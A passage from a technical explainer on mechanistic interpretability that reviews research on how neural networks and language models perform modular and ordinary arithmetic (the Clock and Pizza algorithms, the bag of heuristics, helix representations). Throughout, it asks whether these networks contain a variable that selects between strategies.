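The last column tests whether the choice is complete. Once S selects the lexical mechanism, moving the positional pointer should change neither the answer nor the scores. If the scores still change, the swapped part may control a weight, but the model is still a graded mixture. The results should also hold on individual prompts and should not depend on which prompt supplies S, as long as that prompt uses the same mechanism.

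Moving one pointer by itself is already possible to some extent. Zhou measured how the network's state changes when the question is about one position instead of another, and averaged this change over many lists. He then added the average to the state on a new list of four facts, without changing the question. Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the intended position in 84% of cases, compared with 54% for Gemma-3-4B and 36% for Llama-3.1-8B. The average comes from lists with other names and contents, so it can't supply the new answer itself.

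Swapping S could also be informative on ordinary prompts, even though all three pointers agree there. Position is unreliable in the middle of a long list, so forcing the network to rely on it alone should produce more wrong answers, mostly from groups near the right one. But a swap that merely damaged the lexical and reflexive pointers would have the same effect. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the entities that these pointers lead to, the network relied on position and its errors followed this pattern. The researcher would therefore also have to show that swapping S back restores the influence of pointers that had remained intact.

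Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, intervened in this way on a different choice, whether a model answers from its prompt or from its own knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, told it either to rely on the statement or to ignore it, and asked where Paris is. They searched for a single direction in the activations that controls this choice by swapping activations between prompts that differed only in the instruction. They then removed the instruction and set the value along that direction by hand. The fine-tuned model gave both the answer from the statement and the answer from its own knowledge correctly on 83% of examples, compared with 95% when it had the instruction.

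Minder and colleagues also checked the direction's values without intervention. In models that were good at the task, the two instructions produced clearly separate values. The same check would help with entity retrieval, because a selection variable should take a few distinct values on ordinary prompts, whereas a graded weight could take any value in between. But their direction is closer to a task variable than to S, because the instruction changes which answer is correct.

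## Modular addition: several algorithms for one task

Researchers have reported that neural networks learn at least two different algorithms for modular addition, which makes it a natural task in which to look for a selection variable. In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed modulus p, as the hours do on a clock. With p = 12, the sum of 10 and 3 is 1, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and has to return

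$$c = (a + b) \bmod p$$

Many of the experiments use p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible inputs.

### Why networks place numbers on circles

Trained networks often represent each number as a point on a circle:

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the point goes around the circle as a runs from 0 to p. Adding p to a number moves its point k full turns, back to where it started, so adding two numbers modulo p amounts to adding their angles.

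Networks learn this representation without being told to. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) followed a two-layer network as it trained on every pair of inputs. Each neuron's weights began as a mixture of waves of many frequencies, but only one frequency remained after training. The phase (how far a wave is shifted) of the neuron's output wave also came to equal the sum of the phases of its two input waves. A neuron that responds most strongly to a particular a and b therefore most strongly supports the answer a + b.

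### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two algorithms that start from these circles. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a transformer, adds the two angles with the standard trigonometric identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate answer c. The dot product of the two points is the score:

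$$Q_c^{\text{Clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this, but a layer of ReLU neurons has no direct way to multiply its inputs. The Pizza algorithm avoids multiplication by taking the midpoint of the two points:

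$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, at half the angle of a + b. For 10 and 3, half of 390° is 195°. The first cosine is −0.26, so the midpoint is 0.26 from the centre in the opposite direction, at 15°. Doubling either 195° or 15° gives the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, and the areas closest to each line look like pizza slices.

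To double the angle, the Pizza algorithm uses the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

which is never off by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). The same calculation on axes rotated by 45° gives the corresponding sine. Comparing the result with each candidate answer gives the score

$$Q_c^{\text{Pizza}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

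ReLU neurons can compute absolute values easily, since |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

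### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59, each from 80% of the inputs. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so it could only add information from the two numbers together before its ReLU layer.

| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
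| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the representations of a and b affect an answer's score in the same way. It is the average cosine similarity between the score's gradients with respect to the two representations. The Pizza algorithm only uses the sum of the representations, so the gradients are the same. For an exact Clock with one circle, their similarity is cos w(a−b), which averages to zero over all pairs. The 33% for the network with ordinary attention therefore rules out an exact Pizza but doesn't match an exact Clock either.

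Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's score varies among input pairs (a, b) with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means the score depends almost entirely on a − b. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for Pizza networks and 0.4 to 1 for Clock networks.

They also removed everything except one circle from the embedding, the table of vectors that represent the numbers. The constant-attention network was still right on 32.8% of inputs, but its accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

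To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers whose attention ranged from constant (attention rate α = 0) to ordinary (α = 1). Networks with a low α mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with a high α mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher α. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width gives the linear layers more capacity but helps attention less, because each attention weight remains a single number.

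The pattern has exceptions. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza network with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the width in their main experiments. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular embeddings. The others placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out which algorithms those networks used.

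### A choice made in training

The attention rate and the width affect which algorithm a network learns, but they don't change from one input to the next. If a network uses the Pizza algorithm on all 3,481 inputs, a selection variable S would have the same value on all of them. Every source would supply the value the base already has, so swapping S would do nothing. A joint interchange intervention wouldn't help, because no input could supply the other value.

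The attention rate is more like a regime indicator that an investigator sets from outside a model, except that the attention rate influences which mechanism emerges in training. A researcher also couldn't take the missing value of S from another network, because separately trained networks can use different frequencies and encode them along different directions. Activations from a Clock network therefore have no established meaning in a Pizza network.

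One network might still use both algorithms. Zhong and colleagues note that the transition between them is gradual, which suggests that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. But if all the circles contribute to the scores on every input, such a network is a graded mixture of the two. A causal model of it would need a selection variable only if the network relied on the Clock circles for some inputs and the Pizza circles for others.

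### Several copies at once

Networks do contain several copies of the same algorithm at different frequencies. The constant-attention network had three main circles, at frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If the copies are equally strong, the total score of answer c is

$$Q_c = \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

where $w_k$ is the value of w at frequency k. This is a graded mixture in which the first factor is the weight of a copy and the second is its support for c. The weight depends on the input, as the value of S does, but it changes gradually.

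Suppose a network that adds modulo 59 has copies at frequencies 1 and 2. When a − b is 29, a and b are nearly opposite on the first circle and nearly coincide on the second, so the weights are about 0.03 and 0.999. Judging from this input alone, the network seems to have selected the copy at frequency 2, but when a − b is 10, the weights are 0.86 and 0.48, and both copies contribute. Over all inputs, the weight of each copy takes 30 different values.

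Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network used this doubling: each of its three main circles had a partner at twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. A pair that is nearly opposite on the main circle is close together on its partner, so the partner gives the most support where the main circle gives the least. The partners mattered more early in training. Removing them from the finished network reduced accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%.

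*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the combination of frequencies as majority voting. Each neuron's contribution to the scores has a bias that depends on the neuron's frequency and phase, but these biases largely cancel when the network sums the contributions of many different neurons. The network therefore doesn't need a component that selects which frequency to use.

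### Swapping the difference

Let the base input be (10, 10), with a sum of 20 and a difference a − b of 0, and let the source input be (30, 4), with a difference of 26. If a researcher could give the base the source's difference while keeping its sum fixed, the graded account predicts that the network would produce the same scores as it does on (23, 56), the only input with that sum and difference modulo 59.

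The formula for the three main circles gives these values:

| | Difference of 0 | Difference of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at frequency 17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Weight at frequency 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Weight at frequency 44 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Score of the correct answer, 20 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Highest score of a wrong answer | 1.94 | 0.82 |
| Margin | 1.06 | 0.07 |

The margin shrinks to about a fifteenth of its original size, but the answer is still 20. Under this formula, no change to a − b can make a wrong answer score higher than the correct one, because the correct answer receives the full weight of every copy.

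In a real network, noise can exceed a margin of 0.07, so some swaps may produce errors. But a researcher could hardly tell a successful swap from an inert alignment by the answers alone, and would have to compare margins instead.

The swap would also be hard to do with DAS, because the weight is the length of the midpoint vector, the vector's direction encodes a + b, and no fixed subspace encodes the length alone. A researcher could instead rescale the vector for one circle, which would change that copy's weight without changing its top answer.

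### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connected points. It is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

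Their algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors that have no common divisor, the remainders for those factors determine any number below the modulus. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If a sum has remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it has remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

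A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for a given frequency. At frequency 17, for instance, neighbouring points represent numbers that are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 more than a multiple of 59. Neighbours are 20 apart at frequency 3 and 4 apart at frequency 44. If c is the correct answer, its two nearest neighbours on each side are:

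| Frequency | Approximate coset, modulo 59 |
|---|---|
| 17 | c − 14, c − 7, c, c + 7, c + 14 |
| 3 | c − 40, c − 20, c, c + 20, c + 40 |
| 44 | c − 8, c − 4, c, c + 4, c + 8 |

Only c is in all three sets. Networks don't compute this intersection explicitly, but adding up the scores has a similar effect, because only c scores highly at every frequency.

McCracken and colleagues also prove how many frequencies this requires. They assume that a network scores each answer by adding cosines at m random frequencies. For modulus n, the correct answer then beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

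$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a margin above 0.5 with at least 90% probability. The required number grows only logarithmically with n, and the number of frequencies in the trained networks followed the same pattern. However, the theorem gives all cosines the same weight, as in the Clock, and leaves out the Pizza's factor, so it doesn't describe how a Pizza network's margin varies with a − b.

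McCracken and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer, as well as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to most neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b at the same frequency. For many training settings, they could replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. With modulus 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, which supports the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem.

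The definition of an approximate coset is so broad, though, that every neuron that computes a wave satisfies it, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof. The claim that networks use approximate cosets therefore adds little to the finding that their neurons compute waves. It describes what the Clock and the Pizza have in common, but it would also fit other ways of combining a and b.

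Several of the same researchers went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues defined it, does not occur naturally in trained networks. They examined the inputs to the first-layer neurons at one frequency in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc, which is the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, although dependence on a − b was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

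They did find a different representation in an MLP that receives the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of added together. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the angles of a and b separate.

Even with these results, the difference that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. Both networks may start from the same disc, but the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b in one and only weakly in the other. In the second network, the later layers could compensate for most of the variation in the midpoint's length. The two networks would then share a first step but use its result differently.

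### How finely to distinguish algorithms

Whether a high-level model needs the strategy-selection variable S depends on what counts as a different algorithm. If a network used the Clock on some inputs and the Pizza on others, a model with separate variables for the Clock's products and the Pizza's midpoint would need S to choose between them. A coarser model could have just one intermediate variable for each frequency, the angle of a + b, and would not need S because both algorithms compute this angle.

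Both models could be correct, since causal abstraction allows a researcher to merge several variables into one. But the merged variable has to behave the same way in both branches. A researcher can test this by taking the angle from an input that the network processes with the Clock and swapping it into a run that uses the Pizza. If the network returns the source input's answer, the coarser model passes the test. A failure would suggest that the distinction between the two algorithms matters for the rest of the computation.

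The XY-first and YZ-first branches share only the final total, so merging them leaves the trivial model. In modular addition, however, merging still leaves the angle at each frequency, which explains part of the method.

The Clock and the Pizza return the same answer on every ordinary input when noise is negligible, but they give different scores. A high-level model can therefore ignore the factor that depends on a − b if it outputs only the answer, but not if it has to reproduce the network's confidence.

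A researcher who distinguishes algorithms too finely will find selection variables everywhere. Even in the absolute value |x|, the sign of x "selects" between keeping x and negating it. The Pizza algorithm takes several absolute values on every input. Calling each combination of signs a separate strategy would split one short procedure into many fragments, none of which can add numbers on all inputs. It is more useful to distinguish strategies when each one is a method for the whole task, as the two orders of addition are.

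### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Language models also represent months and weekdays on circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding the numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around a circle of twelve months.

They tested ordinary sums such as "6+8=" and questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. Llama answered 65% to 71% of the cyclic questions correctly. They then used DAS to look for subspaces that carry the starting month, the offset and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave an IIA of 93.4%, and swapping the offset gave 97.5%. Just after the MLP, swapping the answer gave 85.2%. Scores for weekdays and hours were 94% to 99%, so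 layer 18 seems to combine the two inputs in all three tasks.

Swaps between tasks showed that the combined result was the ordinary sum, not yet reduced modulo 12. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result for "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. Swaps in the other direction are more informative, because sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, and a network that had already reduced them modulo 12 would no longer distinguish them. When Feucht and colleagues copied results from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers. Llama returned the predicted sum in more than 60% of these swaps, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

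Llama's errors also fit this account. It answered every question about months correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher. If Llama moved around a circle, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". Even on questions that Llama got wrong, swaps into addition prompts revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, which means many of the errors must come from converting the sum to a month.

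Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. The table gives Llama's accuracy with offsets of up to one cycle, before and after they zeroed the activations of some of that MLP's neurons.

| Task | No change | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
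| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Ordinary addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

The neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit base-10 numbers rather than cycles of 7, 12 or 24. For 18 + 4, the groups with periods 2 and 5 represent remainders of 0 and 2, which together give a last digit of 2. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons with period 2, Llama gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. The groups therefore work together on the same input, like the copies at different frequencies in the small networks.

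This is evidence that Llama uses the same addition procedure in four tasks, then converts the result in a way that depends on the task. The evidence is weakest for weekdays, where the numbers matched only if Monday counted as 5 in some experiments and Saturday as 0 in another. Feucht and colleagues also studied only one language model, so other models may handle cyclic concepts differently.

Their high-level model contains a variable that resembles S, which they call the base. It is 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 24 for hours and infinity for ordinary addition. With a sum of 10, a base of 12 gives October and a base of 7 gives Wednesday. But the base is a task variable, because it changes which answer is correct. Feucht and colleagues also did not search for the base in the network or study how Llama converts the sum into an answer. Their swaps suggest only that information about the base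 lies outside the swapped subspaces, since a sum from an addition prompt still became a month in a question about months.

A selection variable could exist within the conversion. Llama might look up the month directly when the sum is at most 12 and subtract 12 first when it is higher. The drop in accuracy above 12 would fit this, but also a single lookup that works less well for larger numbers. Accuracy on months keeps falling, from 68% for sums in the second cycle to 31% in the third. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to find a part of the network that represents whether the sum exceeds 12, and change it while holding the sum fixed.

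## Arithmetic in language models as a bag of heuristics

Language models can answer arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out any steps. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that they do this with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table of answers. Each of many neurons responds to a simple pattern in the numbers, such as a result between 150 and 180, and makes the answers that fit it slightly more likely.

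The experiments indicate that many heuristics act on each prompt at once. This leaves little role for a strategy-selection variable S, although the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests that the network has many strategies for one task and perhaps such a variable.

### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied the language models Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained two numbers, one of the four basic operators and an equals sign. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to produce it in one step. To find which components affected the answer, they replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation on another, randomly chosen prompt. They measured how much this shifted probability from the original prompt's answer to the other prompt's answer.

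In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. With average activations everywhere outside this circuit, its faithfulness was 0.96 on average across the four operators. The definition is

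$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

where NL is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer. It is measured for the circuit c, for the whole network M, and for a network in which every component has its average activation (∅). Faithfulness is not the same as accuracy. NL is 1 whenever the correct answer comes first, so a value of 0.96 means that the circuit ranked a wrong answer first on at least some prompts.

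Very few neurons in the later MLPs had a large effect. For each operator, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or about 3,200 neurons over 16 layers.

Many of these neurons activated in recognizable patterns. Some responded when an operand or the result fell in a certain range, left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, or contained certain digits. Others responded when the two operands were equal. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish direct heuristics, which depend on both operands and promote matching results, from indirect heuristics, which respond to one operand and pass information to later layers.

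To classify a neuron, they compared it with a long list of candidate patterns. For a pattern that covered k prompts, they took the k prompts on which the neuron was most active or, for direct heuristics, contributed most to the answer. They counted a match if the pattern covered at least 60% of those prompts. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one heuristic.

The standard is stricter for some patterns than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron with no preference would overlap with that pattern by about 50%, and a weak preference is enough to reach 60%. If a pattern covers a tenth of the prompts, a neuron with no preference would overlap with it by only about 10%. The classification alone therefore doesn't establish that the network relies on these patterns.

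Removing the neurons is a better test. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues set its neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic's pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others. In a second experiment, they used each prompt's operands and correct result to predict which heuristics would support the answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

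### How simple rules can pick out one answer

The correct answer to 226 − 68 is 158. For illustration, suppose that three rules apply to this prompt, and each adds one point to every number that fits it:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
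| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first rule corresponds to a real neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, but the other two rules and the points are invented. Only 158 scores three points. It would tie with 168 and 178 without the third rule, and with all the other numbers from 150 to 160 without the rule about the last digit.

A neuron can respond to the result before the network has computed it, because a rule about the result is also a rule about pairs of operands. The neuron for 150 to 180 responds to 226 − 68, 300 − 140 and every other pair with a difference in that range. It therefore has to subtract approximately, and a neuron for results that end in 8 has to subtract modulo 10. The bag of heuristics divides a hard problem into easier ones, but it doesn't explain how each neuron does its part of the computation.

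### One trigger for each rule

The high-level model that this suggests has a separate variable for each heuristic, its trigger $T_i$, which is 1 if the heuristic applies and 0 if it doesn't:

$$T_i = t_i(x), \qquad Y_a = \sum_i T_i\, v_i(a), \qquad O = \text{the answer } a \text{ with the highest } Y_a$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is the support that heuristic i gives to answer a. In a real network, a neuron's activation takes the place of $T_i$ and can have any strength. The model is a special case of a graded mixture in which the triggers are the weights and each heuristic's support for an answer is the same on every input.

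A selection variable with k values can put a model into k different states, one for each branch. With m triggers there are up to $2^m$ combinations, and several triggers are usually on at once. A researcher could call the whole combination S, but swapping it would have the wrong effect. In a gated model, the selected branch still processes the base input. In the many-triggers model, the output depends on the operands only through the triggers. If T stands for all of them together, then

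$$H_{T \leftarrow s}(b) = H(s)$$

so the model simply returns the source's answer.

Swapping some of the triggers gives an answer that is correct for neither input. In this case, the base is 226 − 68 = 158, the source is 212 − 69 = 143, and the example has two more rules, one for results that end in 3 and one for results between 120 and 150.

| Triggers taken from the source | Rules that apply after the swap | Answer |
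|---|---|---|
| None | 150–180, 140–160, ends in 8 | 158 |
| Last digit | 150–180, 140–160, ends in 3 | 153 |
| Ranges | 120–150, 140–160, ends in 8 | 148 |
| All | 120–150, 140–160, ends in 3 | 143 |

If S chose between two complete methods of subtraction, swapping it would leave the answer at 158. The triggers change the answer because they carry information about the result.

Swaps in real networks produce similar mixtures. In *Modular Arithmetic* (the title refers to separate modules, not to sums that wrap around), Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons sensitive to the units, tens or hundreds digit. For example, if the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773, swapping the units neurons should give 573. On prompts like these, without carries, swaps changed Llama 3 8B's answer to the predicted mixture 51% of the time for the units, 33% for the tens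 and 68.5% for the hundreds.

The rates for Llama 3 70B were lower, between 15% and 33.5%. All of these figures come from the most successful of several thresholds for including neurons, so they may be somewhat too high. The groups were also large. In Llama 3 8B, they together contained an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

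The ablations also suggest that several heuristics contribute to the same answer. Removing one heuristic caused wrong answers on about three in ten of the prompts that fit its pattern. If ten heuristics apply to a prompt and each removal causes a wrong answer at that rate, about three of the ten removals would do so on average. If S had selected one heuristic to produce the answer, at most one removal could cause a wrong answer. This estimate is rough because a neuron can belong to several heuristics, so removing one heuristic may damage others. A stricter test would use heuristics with no neurons in common and count the harmful removals for each prompt.

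### Why the heuristics fail

In a gated model, S could cause an error by choosing a branch that handles the input badly. A bag of heuristics might instead fail because too few heuristics apply. Nikankin and colleagues tested the second explanation on 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more associated heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

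In the example with three rules, this would be like the last rule applying to 226 − 68 but adding only 0.1 points to 158. The total for 158 would be 2.1, barely ahead of 168 and 178, so a small disturbance could change the answer. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because the difference was small and errors depend on how much support the best wrong answer receives as well as on support for the correct one.

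A network might also have learned an earlier method that it still uses on some inputs. Nikankin and colleagues looked for one in training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, when the network first did arithmetic adequately, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and those already present at a given checkpoint accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy on previously correct prompts to almost zero.

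This is evidence against a separate method that could take over when the heuristics fail. But it covers only prompts Pythia answered correctly, and with operands up to 300, the fully trained model got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

### What could select a strategy here?

The operator is the most obvious candidate for a strategy-selection variable. It has four values, and an attention head in layer 2 of Llama3-8B attends to it. Nikankin and colleagues also report that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operator are unique to that operator.

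Their overlap figures suggest a smaller share. For an average pair of operators, the neurons important to both make up 54% of those important to either. If each operator has 3,200 important neurons, the two share about 2,240, so only about 30% of each operator's neurons are not important to the other. The overlap also depends on how researchers rank the neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons for each digit position, addition and subtraction had only 9% to 20% in common.

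Even if the sets had no neurons in common, the operator would select a task rather than a strategy, because it affects the correct answer. Replacing the minus sign in 226 − 68 with a plus sign changes the answer from 158 to 294.

The format of the problem is a better candidate because it can change while the correct answer stays the same. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% as word problems. One possible reason for these differences is that the network has a different circuit for each format.

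Naganna and colleagues identified the important neurons for each format and took those shared by all three. Removing these neurons harmed performance in every format. Keeping only these neurons in the later MLPs preserved most of the performance, although multiplication and division needed more neurons than addition and subtraction. This suggests that the formats mostly rely on the same neurons in these layers. The experiments left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the network could still select between different ways of parsing the problem before it calculates.

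Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the network solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When the failed prompt was in symbols, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying those of random neurons repaired almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different one.

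The removals support that conclusion better than the repairs do. In the many-triggers model, the triggers from a successful run already determine the correct answer, so copying them could repair a failed run even if that run had used a different circuit. The design of Naganna and colleagues also includes copying activations from a run with different operands. If those activations carry the answer, the network should return the other run's answer.

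The heuristic for equal operands is closer to a separate strategy. A neuron in layer 30 of Llama3-8B responds to prompts such as 147 − 147 and promotes 0, which is a shortcut because any number minus itself is 0. But this would involve a selection variable only if the network stopped using the other heuristics when the operands are equal.

To test this, a researcher could run 147 − 147 while replacing the last-digit neurons' activations with those from a prompt whose result ends in 3. In the many-triggers model, the score for 0 would fall and the score for 3 would rise, even if 0 still scored highest. In a gated model, neither score would change, because S would have disconnected the last-digit neurons. The researcher would also have to show that some part of the network controls the disconnection and that setting that part by hand reconnects the neurons.

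### Rival accounts of addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add numbers using a version of the Clock algorithm from modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues also studied the first two, so both explanations cover those models, although Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers up to 99.

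They found that these networks represent a number a as a "generalized helix", which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$B(a) = \Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\Big] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

For 47 + 36, the position on the circle with period 10 moves 7 tenths of the way around and then another 6 tenths. It ends at 3 tenths, so the last digit is 3. The position on the circle with period 100 ends at 83 hundredths, and the position along the straight line distinguishes 83 from 183.

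To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and inserted the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 for the network's actual activations and up to 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the algorithm's central step, which combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, so that step remains a hypothesis.

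If GPT-J adds this way, it follows the same procedure for every pair of numbers, and all the circles contribute each time, so no selection among them is needed. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods, partly because the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B. Using several methods would not by itself require S, since the network could add their contributions together on every input.

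In 2025, Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, one pathway estimates the size of the result while another determines its last digit. For 47 + 36, the first might narrow the answer to the numbers from 79 to 87, and only one of these ends in 3. Finding 83 takes both pathways, so they are parts of one algorithm rather than alternatives for S to choose between. Replacing the second pathway's 3 with the 5 it computes for 21 + 14 should change the answer to 85.

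*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another account without a gate, based on the final layer of Qwen3-4B as it adds three 10-digit numbers. In this account, the network estimates the carry into each column as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. Small errors in the estimate can push it across a threshold and make the digit wrong by one. Rounding produces a few discrete cases, as S would, but each case gives a different answer.

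### Do the accounts conflict?

Some heuristics could be what the digit groups or the circles look like when neurons are examined one at a time. Baeumel and colleagues explored this in a small qualitative analysis of Llama 3 8B, which comes closest among these studies to a direct comparison. In each layer from 15 to 24, they took the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit position and plotted how each neuron responded to different digits. A neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and a neuron for results between 900 and 999 belonged to the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits for individual digits. The analysis included no new interventions, so this remains a possible interpretation of the neurons' patterns.

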